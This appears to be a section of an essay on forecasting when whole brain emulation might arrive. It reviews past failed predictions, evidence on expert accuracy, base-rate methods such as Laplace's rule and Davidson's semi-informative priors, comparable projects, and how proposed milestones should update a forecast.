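### Dalrymple and the worm

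In a 2011 comment on LessWrong, David Dalrymple, known as davidad, said he expected to finish simulating the worm C. elegans in two to three years. The worm has 302 neurons, compared with 86 billion in the human brain that Markram was forecasting. Asterisk quotes Dalrymple as writing that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating the worm were still an open problem in 2020. He later proposed a crash programme to emulate a human before 2040.

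When other readers pressed him for numbers, he gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by June 2014, and a 99.8% chance by the start of 2020. One reader asked to bet against him at those odds. Another thought the estimate looked like the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Dalrymple cheerfully agreed, and said that knowing about the fallacy doesn't make it go away.

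The failure of the 76% forecast is easy to excuse, because a well-calibrated person who says 76% is wrong about one time in four. The failure of the 99.8% forecast is harder to excuse, since it allowed for only one miss in 500. He had set aside about 0.16% for the worm being hard enough to take eight years, and 0.04% for a disaster that stopped neuroscience altogether. He left almost no room for more ordinary failures, such as abandoning the project, which Asterisk reports he did in 2012. OpenWorm, a separate effort to simulate the animal, still exists but has made little scientific progress in ten years because it lacks the data.

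Dalrymple was right about the method, however. He argued in 2011 that the wiring map alone wouldn't be much help, and that researchers had to stimulate individual neurons thousands of times and record how the rest responded. Randi and colleagues published measurements of that kind in 2023, and a model fitted to them now predicts the worm's short responses well. Dalrymple understood the problem better than nearly everybody else and was still wrong about the date by more than a decade. His plan for a human emulation may likewise be right about the biology even if its 2040 date is wrong.

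### Kurzweil

Dalrymple called himself a disciple of the inventor Ray Kurzweil and said this made him prone to ridiculously early dates. Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*, brought uploading to a large audience. It predicts effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and gives the end of the 2030s as a conservative date for uploading a person. Playboy's *The Singularity* (2010) described Kurzweil as someone who "confidently predicts" that intelligence will soon cross a profound threshold.

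The first of these dates looks rather good now, but not because of progress toward emulation. Kurzweil expected the software to come largely from reverse engineering the brain, and the AI of the 2020s came instead from machine learning, trained mostly on text. He got the date about right and the method mostly wrong, the reverse of Dalrymple's result. The uploading date is still ahead. To meet it, somebody would have to upload a human within about 13 years, which is sooner than even Schons expects a generic emulation. That prediction will probably fail too unless AI does most of the research.

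### Do experts predict better than other people?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 dated predictions of when AI would arrive. They reported that expert predictions contradicted one another considerably and were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from old predictions that had already failed. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

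The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. One column recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning expert intuition without further argument, and the analysis had apparently treated this as a list of experts. This split the predictions into groups of 62 and 33, and some people, including Kurzweil, had predictions in both. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was a mistake.

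Armstrong then sorted the data again into four groups, which AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* published:

| Group | AI expected in 10 to 25 years | AI expected after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

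The groups look quite different after all, with people working directly on AGI the most optimistic and people outside the field the least. Specialists may have known more, or optimists may be more likely to become specialists, and we can't tell which from the table. After the correction, every group except "everyone else" still favored dates 10 to 25 years away, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* also reports that old predictions looked much like newer ones, which is weak evidence that people weren't changing their dates much as they learned more.

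Schons's late 2040s date was about 22 years away when he gave it, so it falls inside that popular window. This is only mildly suspicious, because he reached the date by working through a list of steps and costs, and some projects do take 22 years. Sandberg's 2064 was 50 years away when he published it and the neuroscientists' 2125 was about a century away, so both fall outside the window.

People who publish dates also seem to be more hopeful than their colleagues. The computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed researchers in the 1970s, and most of them correctly thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. The best-known individual predictions from before 1980 were for earlier years. Forecasts for brain emulation are similarly split today, with Schons predicting the 2040s and the surveyed neuroscientists predicting 2125.

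### How far ahead anyone can see

Research on long-range forecasting is limited. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that writers usually pick a few striking successes or failures, depending on what they want to prove. A proper experiment takes at least ten years to produce a result. Old predictions are a poor substitute because many are too vague to score and few come with a probability, though Markram's hologram prediction is easy to check.

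The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997, covering the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They chose topics that rarely change, such as national borders and the list of countries with nuclear weapons, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the topics where specialists had no advantage at short range.

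That last result suggests testing whether emulation experts can predict the next five years of fly and zebrafish work better than informed outsiders. If they can't, there is little reason to trust them more about the 2040s. Nobody has run that test. The analogy with border forecasts is also loose, because those forecasters can start from how often borders have moved, and there is no such rate for emulated brains.

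In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong and two colleagues studied five cases closely, including Kurzweil's earlier book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement. If that also holds for brain simulation, it favours Sandberg's approach over an intuitive guess at a date, though a model's forecast can't be more reliable than its inputs.

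### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts have also moved to earlier dates. AI Impacts, the group that published Grace's correction, later helped to survey AI researchers about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, similar questions gave 2047. A repeat of the 2024 survey of neuroscientists could also produce earlier dates.

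Measurement has also improved faster than expected. About fifteen years ago, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording showed that the number of neurons researchers could record at once was growing exponentially. In *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, Musacchio (2026) finds that the trend has held for electrodes and that optical methods have increased the number even faster. The estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain has fallen sharply since 2023.

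Mineault notes that neuroscientists who called for a new tool in 2014 often got the capability they wanted, even when the method they proposed for it didn't work. A forecast that somebody will be able to record a million neurons can come true in many more ways than a forecast that a particular team will have a working brain by a particular year, which needs nearly everything to go right. Mineault also lists "very bad at predicting exponential technology" among the faults of his field, and this applies to pessimists as much as to anyone.

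### How much to discount today's dates

The optimists of 2026 draw on the kind of forecast that held up. Schons starts from the cost of mapping a neuron and the number of neurons researchers can record, both of which people have measured for decades. But he predicts a date for a whole working brain, and nobody has yet met such a date, even for a worm. His schedule also resembles Markram's. Markram allowed nine years to get from a rodent brain to a human one, and Schons allows little more than a decade.

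Schons treats missing biological data as the main problem, whereas Markram hoped to get around it. Unlike Markram, Schons also gives error bars and doesn't promise to build the simulation himself. He does want governments and donors to pay for it, though, and his dates assume that they will.

Delays in earlier projects offer a crude way to discount current forecasts. In 2012 Markram expected a rodent brain simulation to take two years, but Blue Brain was still working on its mouse model twelve years later, so that step took at least six times as long as planned. Dalrymple expected the worm to take two to three years, and it is unfinished after fifteen, which is at least five times as long. If Schons's 22-year forecast is also off by a factor of five, the first human emulation would arrive around 2136, close to the neuroscientists' date.

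I wouldn't rely on that figure. These two cases are famous because they failed, and short schedules tend to slip by larger multiples than long ones. The surveys of AI researchers would give a multiplier below one. Schons's own error bars add 20 to 50 years to his date for simulating a human brain, which makes his schedule two to three times as long. The record of earlier predictions fits that range much better than it fits the late 2040s.

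Sandberg's forecast of 2064 needs a different correction, because computing is probably no longer what will decide the date. Markram's 2012 forecast had the same problem: he predicted computing well, but it was the wrong bottleneck. Sandberg's forecast does have strengths. He wasn't asking anyone for money, he gave probabilities, and his model relies on computer prices, the sort of trend that tends to hold.

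Forecasts with early milestones are the easiest to correct. Anyone who noticed in 2015 that no complete rodent brain had been simulated could have dismissed Markram's 2023 forecast. The comparable milestone for Schons is an emulated fly or young zebrafish, which he estimates will exist between 2029 and 2034.

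## Putting probabilities on a goal with no close precedent

If a fly or zebrafish emulation arrives on Schons's schedule, forecasters will be able to check their dates against it. Until then, they have no success rate to consult, because nobody has finished such a project. They can still estimate a probability by combining smaller judgements. The result may be no better than a gut feeling, but other people can see which judgement they disagree with.

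### Whether, and then when

The first two judgements are whether anyone can ever emulate a human brain and, if so, how soon. The second gives a conditional forecast, and combining it with the first gives an overall one. For example, a forecaster might put the chance that emulation is possible at 80% and, if it is, the chance of success at 40% by 2065 and 75% by 2100. Her overall chances would then be 32% by 2065 and 60% by 2100.

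Separating the two questions helps her most as the years pass. In 2026 she puts 32% on an emulation by 2065, 48% on one that is possible but comes later, and 20% on emulation being impossible. If 2065 passes without one, she has to drop the 32% and rescale the other two to total 100%. Her probability that emulation is possible then falls from 80% to 71% (48 ÷ 68), and her probability of one by 2100 falls from 60% to 41%. Four decades without an emulation should lower her confidence even if no experiment fails.

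She could borrow a published figure for the first question. In the 2024 survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, the median neuroscientist gave a 62% probability that an emulation was possible in theory, with recordings from the same animal. But that emulation had to reproduce a particular animal's long-term memories, so a forecaster who only wants a generic emulation should probably start higher.

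Third, she has to judge whether anybody will pay for it. If she puts that at 85% (also an invented figure), her probability by 2100 drops from 60% to 51%. Forecasters who rely on technical trends usually assume 100% here without saying so.

### The latest of several requirements

The "when" question can also be split into parts, because an emulation needs a computer, a map of the brain and a way of turning the map into a working model. It arrives when the last of these is ready, as in Sandberg's 2014 model. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being ready by 2065. The chance that all three are ready by then is 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) if they are independent, and 50% if they always arrive together. For three independent requirements to have a 50% chance of all being ready, each needs a chance of about 79%.

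If every part of the problem has about even odds of being solved by some date, the whole has the same odds only if the parts succeed or fail together, a condition people often overlook. In practice they partly do, because the same money and AI tools could speed up both mapping and modelling. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two futures are equally likely. In one, a large programme is funded and each of three requirements has an 80% chance of being met by 2065, while in the other the field stays small and each has a 20% chance. Each requirement still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all three is 26%, about double what it would be if they were independent and half what it would be if they were perfectly correlated.

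A forecaster can do the same calculation without imagining futures by estimating each probability on the assumption that the earlier requirements are already met. In this example, the first requirement has a 50% chance, the second has a 68% chance if the first is met, and the third has a 76% chance if the first two are met. Multiplying these gives 26% again.

Long lists of requirements can also make the odds look too low, since almost any project seems hopeless when divided into enough steps. Some requirements can be met in more than one way, and a fair list has to include those alternatives. For example, researchers might infer what neurons do from dead tissue, or they might invent tiny probes to measure it in living tissue. If each route had an independent 50% chance, the chance that at least one works would be 75%.

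### Counting the years without success

Instead of taking the project apart, a forecaster can ignore its details and count how long people have tried. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to do this, the rule of succession, using the example of someone who knows nothing about the sun except how many mornings it has risen. The rule assumes that each year has the same unknown chance of success, and that before any evidence every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After n years without success, the chance of success next year is 1/(n + 2). The chance of success at some point in the next m years is

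m / (n + m + 1)

Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008. Counting from then, 18 years have passed without a human emulation and 74 remain until the end of 2100, so the rule gives 74 ÷ 93, or about 80%. But we could just as well count from 1952, when Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the equations for the nerve impulse and made it possible to calculate what a neuron does. That makes 74 years without an emulation, and the chance by 2100 drops to about 50%.

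| Start of the count | Failed years | Chance by 2100 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952, equations for the nerve impulse | 74 | 50% | 2101 |
| 1986, wiring of the worm | 40 | 64% | 2067 |
| 2008, emulation roadmap | 18 | 80% | 2045 |
| 2023, BRAIN CONNECTS programme | 3 | 95% | 2030 |

The rule always puts even odds about as many years in the future as have passed since the count began. So it is a coincidence that the table's 2045 is close to Schons's date and its 2067 is close to Sandberg's.

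The last row is unreasonable. Someone who believes that serious work began only in 2023 should think success by 2030 less likely than someone who dates the start to 1952, but the rule gives them a much higher probability. This happens because only failed years lower the rule's estimate. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. If Sandberg and Bostrom had applied it in 2008 and counted no earlier years as failures, they would have put the chance of a human emulation by 2018 at 91%.

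### A more careful version

Tom Davidson ran into the same problem with AGI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, keeps Laplace's arithmetic but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- the year in which serious efforts began;
- the chance of success in the first trial, which Laplace in effect sets at 50%;
- how quickly failures should lower that chance, which Davidson calls the number of "virtual successes";
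- what counts as a trial, for instance a calendar year or a given increase in research effort.

The first-trial chance matters most. Davidson looked for evidence about it in several groups of past achievements and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 per year for AGI, with a central value of 1 in 300. The third input, the number of virtual successes, determines how much each failure lowers the estimate. If a forecaster starts with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and 100 years pass without success, the chance falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, which is Davidson's preferred setting. It falls only to 1 in 110 with ten virtual successes, and to 1 in 1,100 with a tenth of one.

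With one virtual success and a first-year chance of 1/N, the chance of success over the next m years, after n years of failure, is m / (N + n + m − 1). Nobody has worked out a first-year chance for brain emulation, so the table uses the values Davidson considered for AGI to illustrate what they would imply for a human emulation by 2100.

| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1952 | Counting from 2008 |
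|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 50% | 80% |
| 1 in 50 | 38% | 52% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 39% |
| 1 in 300 | 17% | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 7% |

The start date matters little once the forecaster begins with a realistic view of how hard the project is, because someone who expected centuries of work learns little from a few decades of failure. The remaining argument is about the first column, where a reasonable person could pick almost any row below the first.

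Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method with diagrams, though it mistakenly gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. The 4% is Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036, calculated from a first-year chance of 1 in 300. On the LessWrong copy, one reader objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone to give it a probability, and called the method useless.

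The objection applies at least as well to emulation, since arguably nobody has yet made a first attempt at a human brain. Davidson reasonably answers that the trials are only a convenient way to describe a spread of probabilities over the total time needed. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 means a 25% chance of finishing within 100 years of serious effort and a 50% chance within 299. A sceptic can dispute those figures without believing in trials, but the figures are still guesses.

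Davidson concedes that the method ignores how close the technology is, which for many people is the best evidence available. It therefore overstates the chance of near-term success. At 1 in 300, counting from 2008, it gives a human emulation about a 3% chance by the end of 2036, although researchers have yet to map a whole mouse brain. The method can also predict success far too late. In 2021 Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%. By early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and models based on computing power put their central estimates in the 2030s. People had watched AI improve, which the method does not take into account.

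Calendar years do not measure research effort either. If the number of people working directly on emulation rose from 500 to 5,000, they would put in as many researcher-years in a decade as the present 500 would in a century. When Davidson defined trials by growth in research effort or computing, the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 rose two- to fourfold. A forecaster who expects a large emulation programme should likewise give each of its years more weight than a year since 2008.

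A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the same prior should work for other ambitious technologies, such as mind reading or a cure for ageing. Davidson used a similar idea as a check. If ten fields are each trying to build something transformative, and the method predicts several successes per decade, the starting chances must be too high. That check led to the cap of 1 in 100 for AGI, and it is a good reason to be suspicious of the upper rows of the table for emulation too.

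### Which past projects does it resemble?

The first-year chance usually comes from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. Davidson thought the most relevant class for AGI was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. The 11 past examples Davidson listed took a median of 75 years to complete. Using that median directly gives a first-year chance of about 1 in 76, and a human emulation would then have a 44% chance of arriving by 2100 counting from 2008, or 33% counting from 1952. Davidson preferred 1 in 300, partly because all 11 projects succeeded and the list leaves out goals that scientists pursued for a century and then abandoned.

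For a more specific comparison, people who write about emulation mostly use the Human Genome Project. It ran from 1990 to 2003 and turned a slow laboratory technique into an industrial one, while the price of reading each letter of DNA fell steeply. Mapping a brain is rather like that, and Sandberg based his scanning time on the project, though he suggested refining the estimate with other projects that scaled up a measuring technique. But the genome project only had to deliver a sequence, while an emulation project also has to run a person from the map it produces.

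Fusion power fits that last stage better. Physicists have known since before the 1950s that fusion works, because the sun runs on it, just as everyone knows that brains work. The difficulty has been getting many demanding components to perform together, and after some seventy years no fusion plant supplies an electricity grid. A forecaster who used only fusion as a comparison would expect emulation in the next century at the earliest. But fusion researchers have always been able to track their progress by measuring how much energy comes out for the energy they put in. Emulation researchers have no agreed measure of progress, which could mean they are further behind than the fusion researchers were, or just that they started later.

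Large telescopes and particle accelerators match emulation in cost and in the number of parts that have to work, and they also finish late. NASA once planned to launch the James Webb Space Telescope in 2007, and it launched in December 2021. But its designers were building a bigger, colder version of telescopes that already worked, so the doubt was about the schedule and the budget. Nobody has built a smaller version of an emulated human brain. If somebody emulated a mouse brain, the human project would look much more like a telescope, and forecasters could reasonably switch from estimating whether it will work to estimating how late it will be.

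The newest comparison covers only one part of the problem, which is predicting how each neuron and synapse behaves from detailed images of dead brain tissue, including its molecules. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) want to train software to do this, and they compare the task with AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They say AlphaFold was made possible by a large standardised collection of data and by tests that rewarded good predictions on new cases. Biologists had been adding protein structures to a shared archive for about fifty years before AlphaFold learned from them. Kording and colleagues say the matching collection for brains, with images and recordings from the same tissue, doesn't exist yet. AlphaFold's success is therefore encouraging about what happens after the data arrive,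 but it doesn't help forecasters estimate when that will be.

The genome project is a fair guide to mapping the brain, protein folding to inferring function, and fusion to making everything work together. A single base rate for the whole project would have to average the genome project, which succeeded in 13 years, with fusion, which researchers have pursued for seventy. It makes more sense to estimate a date for each stage from its own comparison and use the latest one, which gives later forecasts than the genome comparison alone.

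### Mixing in advanced AI

All of these base rates come from projects that people carried out themselves, so they stop applying if AI takes over most research. The simplest way to allow for this is to forecast each kind of future separately, then weight the results by how likely each future is. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI can automate research by 2040, and that the chance of a human emulation by 2100 is 80% if it can and 25% if it can't. The overall chance of an emulation by 2100 is then 58%.

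0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.58

Someone who accepts the 80% and the 25% but gives only a 20% chance of such AI by 2040 gets 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 36%. The two people's forecasts for brain emulation would differ by 22 points even if they agreed on all the neuroscience. On these numbers, each additional ten points of probability on such AI by 2040 raises the forecast by 5.5 points.

Published forecasts could justify either the 60% or the 20%, depending on what "AI that can automate research" means. Sarma and colleagues report that a survey of AI researchers gave 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but a median of 2116 for the full automation of human labour. The second definition requires deployment as well as ability, and that difference moved the date by 69 years. Emulation depends on what AI can do, at least in neuroscience, so the earlier kind of date is the one to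 use. The machines would also need laboratories, which neither definition guarantees.

The 80% estimate also needs justifying, because it has to allow for disasters, bans and a loss of interest, and it assumes that AI can finish the laboratory work within a few decades. Cutting it to 50% lowers the 58% to 40%, nearly as large a drop as cutting the odds of early AI.

The 25% is easy to set too low. "Otherwise" includes every future in which the AI arrives in 2041 or 2055, which would still leave it decades to work before 2100. A forecaster who thinks the AI will probably arrive by 2060 shouldn't use the number she would give for a century without it. She could divide the futures into three groups instead of two.

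Some forecasters think AI would make little difference to uploading for years. will_aldred (2024) asked Metaculus users *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, and in November 2025, 76 forecasters gave it a 1% chance. On a companion question, users gave a 65% chance that radical life extension would be widely available five years after AGI. They apparently expect AGI to speed up biology a great deal but doubt that it would upload anyone quickly, which puts them at odds with the lag of about a year in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. A 1% chance within five years is consistent with an 80% chance by 2100 only for someone who expects the lag to last for decades.

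### How to read a median

It helps to check what a survey or forecasting site asked before using its figures. A survey can fix the probability and ask for a year ("by which year are you 50% confident?") or fix the year and ask for a probability ("how likely is it by 2100?"). The two should give matching answers but often don't. Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question about AI can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

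The 2024 survey of neuroscientists asked only for years, so we don't know what probability its respondents would have given for 2100. Their rounded answers are consistent with a chance by 2100 of anywhere from about a quarter to two fifths, and a 15-year shift caused by the wording would change that estimate by about as much. A difference of a few percentage points between surveys with different wording is therefore not meaningful.

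Some forecasts depend on conditions that are easy to miss. The 1% chance that emulation will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence comes from a Metaculus question that will resolve as "Ambiguous", with nobody scored, if no human-level digital intelligence of any kind has arrived by the start of 2060. The 1% therefore leaves out futures in which AI stalls for decades, which is when emulation would have the best chance of arriving first. Metaculus also asks how many people will be uploaded in the busiest five-year period if a brain is emulated by 2100. The median answer was 82,500. Without the condition, that figure would sound like a prediction that tens of thousands of people will be uploaded this century.

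A median can also mislead when opinion is divided. If 51 people on a panel of 101 say 2050 and 50 say "never", the median is 2050, but it becomes "never" if one person switches. Opinion was less sharply split in the neuroscience survey, but the median chance of decoding memories from a preserved brain, 41%, still fell between clusters of answers around 10% and 75%.

Still, 41% is a reasonable number to use. An outsider who can't tell which camp is right and gives them equal weight should be at about 42%. But she should hold that estimate much less firmly than someone who got it from a panel that agreed, because one good experiment could show which camp is right and move her most of the way to 10% or 75%.

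Long tails are another reason to look past the median. An average date would be meaningless for forecasts as spread out as those on Metaculus, since any chance of "never" makes it infinite. Tails also depend on what a model leaves out. In Sandberg's model, the growth of computing eventually flattens, so a project that hasn't succeeded by 2100 probably never will. Sandberg puts the remaining chance of success after this century at about 10%, whereas the Metaculus crowd gives a 25% chance to dates after 2204.

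Community forecasts can also be checked against one another. The Metaculus crowd gives a 25% chance of a human emulation by the end of 2041, a 1% chance of mind uploading before AGI and a 1% chance of it within the five years after AGI. If these all refer to the same achievement, about 23 of the 25 points must lie in the narrow set of futures where AGI arrives by 2036 and the emulation follows more than five years later but before 2042. The questions drew different forecasters, and "mind uploading" may suggest copying a particular person, which is harder. Even so, anybody who quotes the 25% next to either 1% should explain how they fit together.

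### Results to watch for

Forecasters can improve probabilities like these only by learning more, and brain emulation has no agreed milestones for them to learn from. Zanichelli and colleagues say the lack of standard evaluation criteria is one of the field's main problems. They want to test an emulation's behaviour in a virtual body and its responses to deliberate interference, as well as how well it predicts neural activity. Kording and colleagues add that researchers should agree on the tests and register them before announcing results, which would make it harder to call a striking video a milestone after the fact.

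Five results would make reasonable milestones. Nobody has published forecasts for all of them, so some of what follows is inferred from arguments on each side.

The first is a worm emulation that predicts behaviour it wasn't fitted to. Researchers would fit the model to worms crawling and feeding, freeze it, and then use it to predict what real worms do in a new situation, such as after a laser has destroyed a particular neuron. A model that has only memorised patterns of activity would probably fail. Schons gives three to eight years for a fly or zebrafish, so optimists should expect a worm emulation within ten years or so, although worms are harder to record than some larger animals. The median neuroscientist gave a worm emulation even odds by 2045. People who think AI will determine the date needn't expect one until that AI arrives, but should expect one very soon afterwards.

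A fly emulation that learns would be a much harder test. Researchers could pair a smell with a mild shock for real flies and for the virtual one, then compare how well each avoids the smell an hour later and the next day. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by whether their learning holds up for seconds, days or years. A virtual fly that passed the next-day test would be the first to show that anybody had the plasticity rules roughly right. The optimists' plan includes work on plasticity, so they should expect such a fly in the 2030s. Byrnes, who thinks that copying the brain requires understanding it, would expect the copy to drift away from the real flies and its builders to be unable to identify why. djbinder, who takes the AI view, expects the rules to be found within 3 to 12 months of a superintelligence starting work and thinks this is unlikely before then. djbinder also predicts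 that slightly wrong rules would act something like a drug taken for years, leaving a recognisable mind with altered learning and moods. In a fly, those changes might show up only in the next-day test.

Nearly everybody expects a complete, proofread map of a mouse brain, with estimates ranging from about five to 15 years. Sceptics generally accept this but doubt that the map will be much use. Forecasters whose timelines depend on AI think software will do the tracing, perhaps well before AGI. The map would be a great achievement, but it would do little to show which of the three positions is right.

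Predicting activity from structure alone would tell them apart much better. Kording and colleagues propose testing such predictions at three scales. Software would predict how strongly the next neuron responds from images of a synapse, how readily a whole cell fires, and how a circuit's activity changes when somebody interferes with it. Each test would use drugs or other disturbances new to the software. Their first candidate is the retina, because it takes in light and sends out spikes, and biologists know its cell types well. They say that if the method fails there, the programme fails.

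Schons's forecast depends on getting this result in the 2030s, because nobody will be able to record every neuron in a mouse by then. Kording and colleagues think it is within reach, partly because the software would need recordings only from each kind of component, in hundreds of classes and states, and could then work on brains that nobody had recorded. People who expect emulation only in the next century should predict success on short reflexes and failure in a cortex, where slow chemical signals and unknown side channels would matter more. djbinder would again expect AI to produce the result soon after it starts running the experiments.

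The last milestone is a memory read from preserved tissue. In a blind version of the test that Sandberg and Bostrom proposed for insects, researchers could teach each of ten flies to avoid one of two smells, then give the preserved brains to a second team to work out which smell each fly had learned to avoid. Guessing would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. In the 2024 survey, 45.6% of the neuroscientists agreed that somebody could in principle read at least one specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, and 32.1% disagreed. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked what else a reader might need, 46.5% chose recordings of changing activity and 43% chose information about the animal's experiences. An optimist about personal emulation should expect the experiment to work in insects within a decade or two. Neuroscientists who expect a human emulation after 2100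 are divided about whether the experiment could ever work. If the wiring holds a lifetime's experience, as djbinder assumes, it should work as soon as somebody can scan well enough.

### What one result should change

Bayes' rule can be used to work out how far a result should move a forecast, based on the chance of seeing that result if the forecast is right and the chance of seeing it if the forecast is wrong. For example, a forecaster who gives even odds to a human emulation by 2100 might put the chance of reaching the worm milestone by 2040 at 70% if a human emulation comes this century and 35% if it doesn't.

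If the worm emulation arrives, her new probability is

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.35) = 0.67

If the worm has not arrived by 2040, the figures become 0.3 and 0.65, and her estimate drops to 32%. By her numbers, the worm has a 52.5% chance of arriving, and the average of 67% and 32%, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is the 50% she started with. If she expects the evidence to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now.

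The same sum for two other milestones, with equally invented likelihoods, gives quite different results.

| Result | Chance if emulation comes by 2100 | Chance if it doesn't | 50% becomes, if the result arrives | 50% becomes, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm emulation by 2040 | 70% | 35% | 67% | 32% |
| Complete mouse map by 2045 | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Memory read from tissue by 2040 | 20% | 4% | 83% | 45% |

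A mouse map should barely encourage her, because she would expect one either way, but its absence in 2045 would mean that something had gone badly wrong. Few people expect the memory experiment to succeed so soon, so success would be strong evidence and failure weak evidence. Journalists will probably treat the mouse map as the stronger evidence, because it will be the bigger and more expensive project.

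Her starting point matters as well. Somebody who begins at 30%, roughly the neuroscientists' estimate for 2100, would move to 46% after the same worm result and to 17% without it. The worm result doubles the odds for both and leaves them about as far apart as before.

Results can also overlap as evidence. If the worm emulation and the structure test each doubled the odds independently, together they would take her from 50% to 80%. But the worm emulation might work because of a method that infers function from structure. In that case the second success was nearly certain once she had seen the first, and she should stay close to the 67% that the first gave her.

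Some forecasters expect the date of human brain emulation to depend on when advanced AI arrives. If that AI hasn't arrived by 2040, the lack of a worm emulation then is weak evidence against their view. The view is hard to test fairly until AI can run a neuroscience laboratory. If five years of such AI's work produce neither a working worm emulation nor an emulated fly that learns, a lag of about a year between the AI and human brain emulation will look very unlikely, and forecasters will need to lower the 80% chance of emulation by 2100 in futures with early AI.
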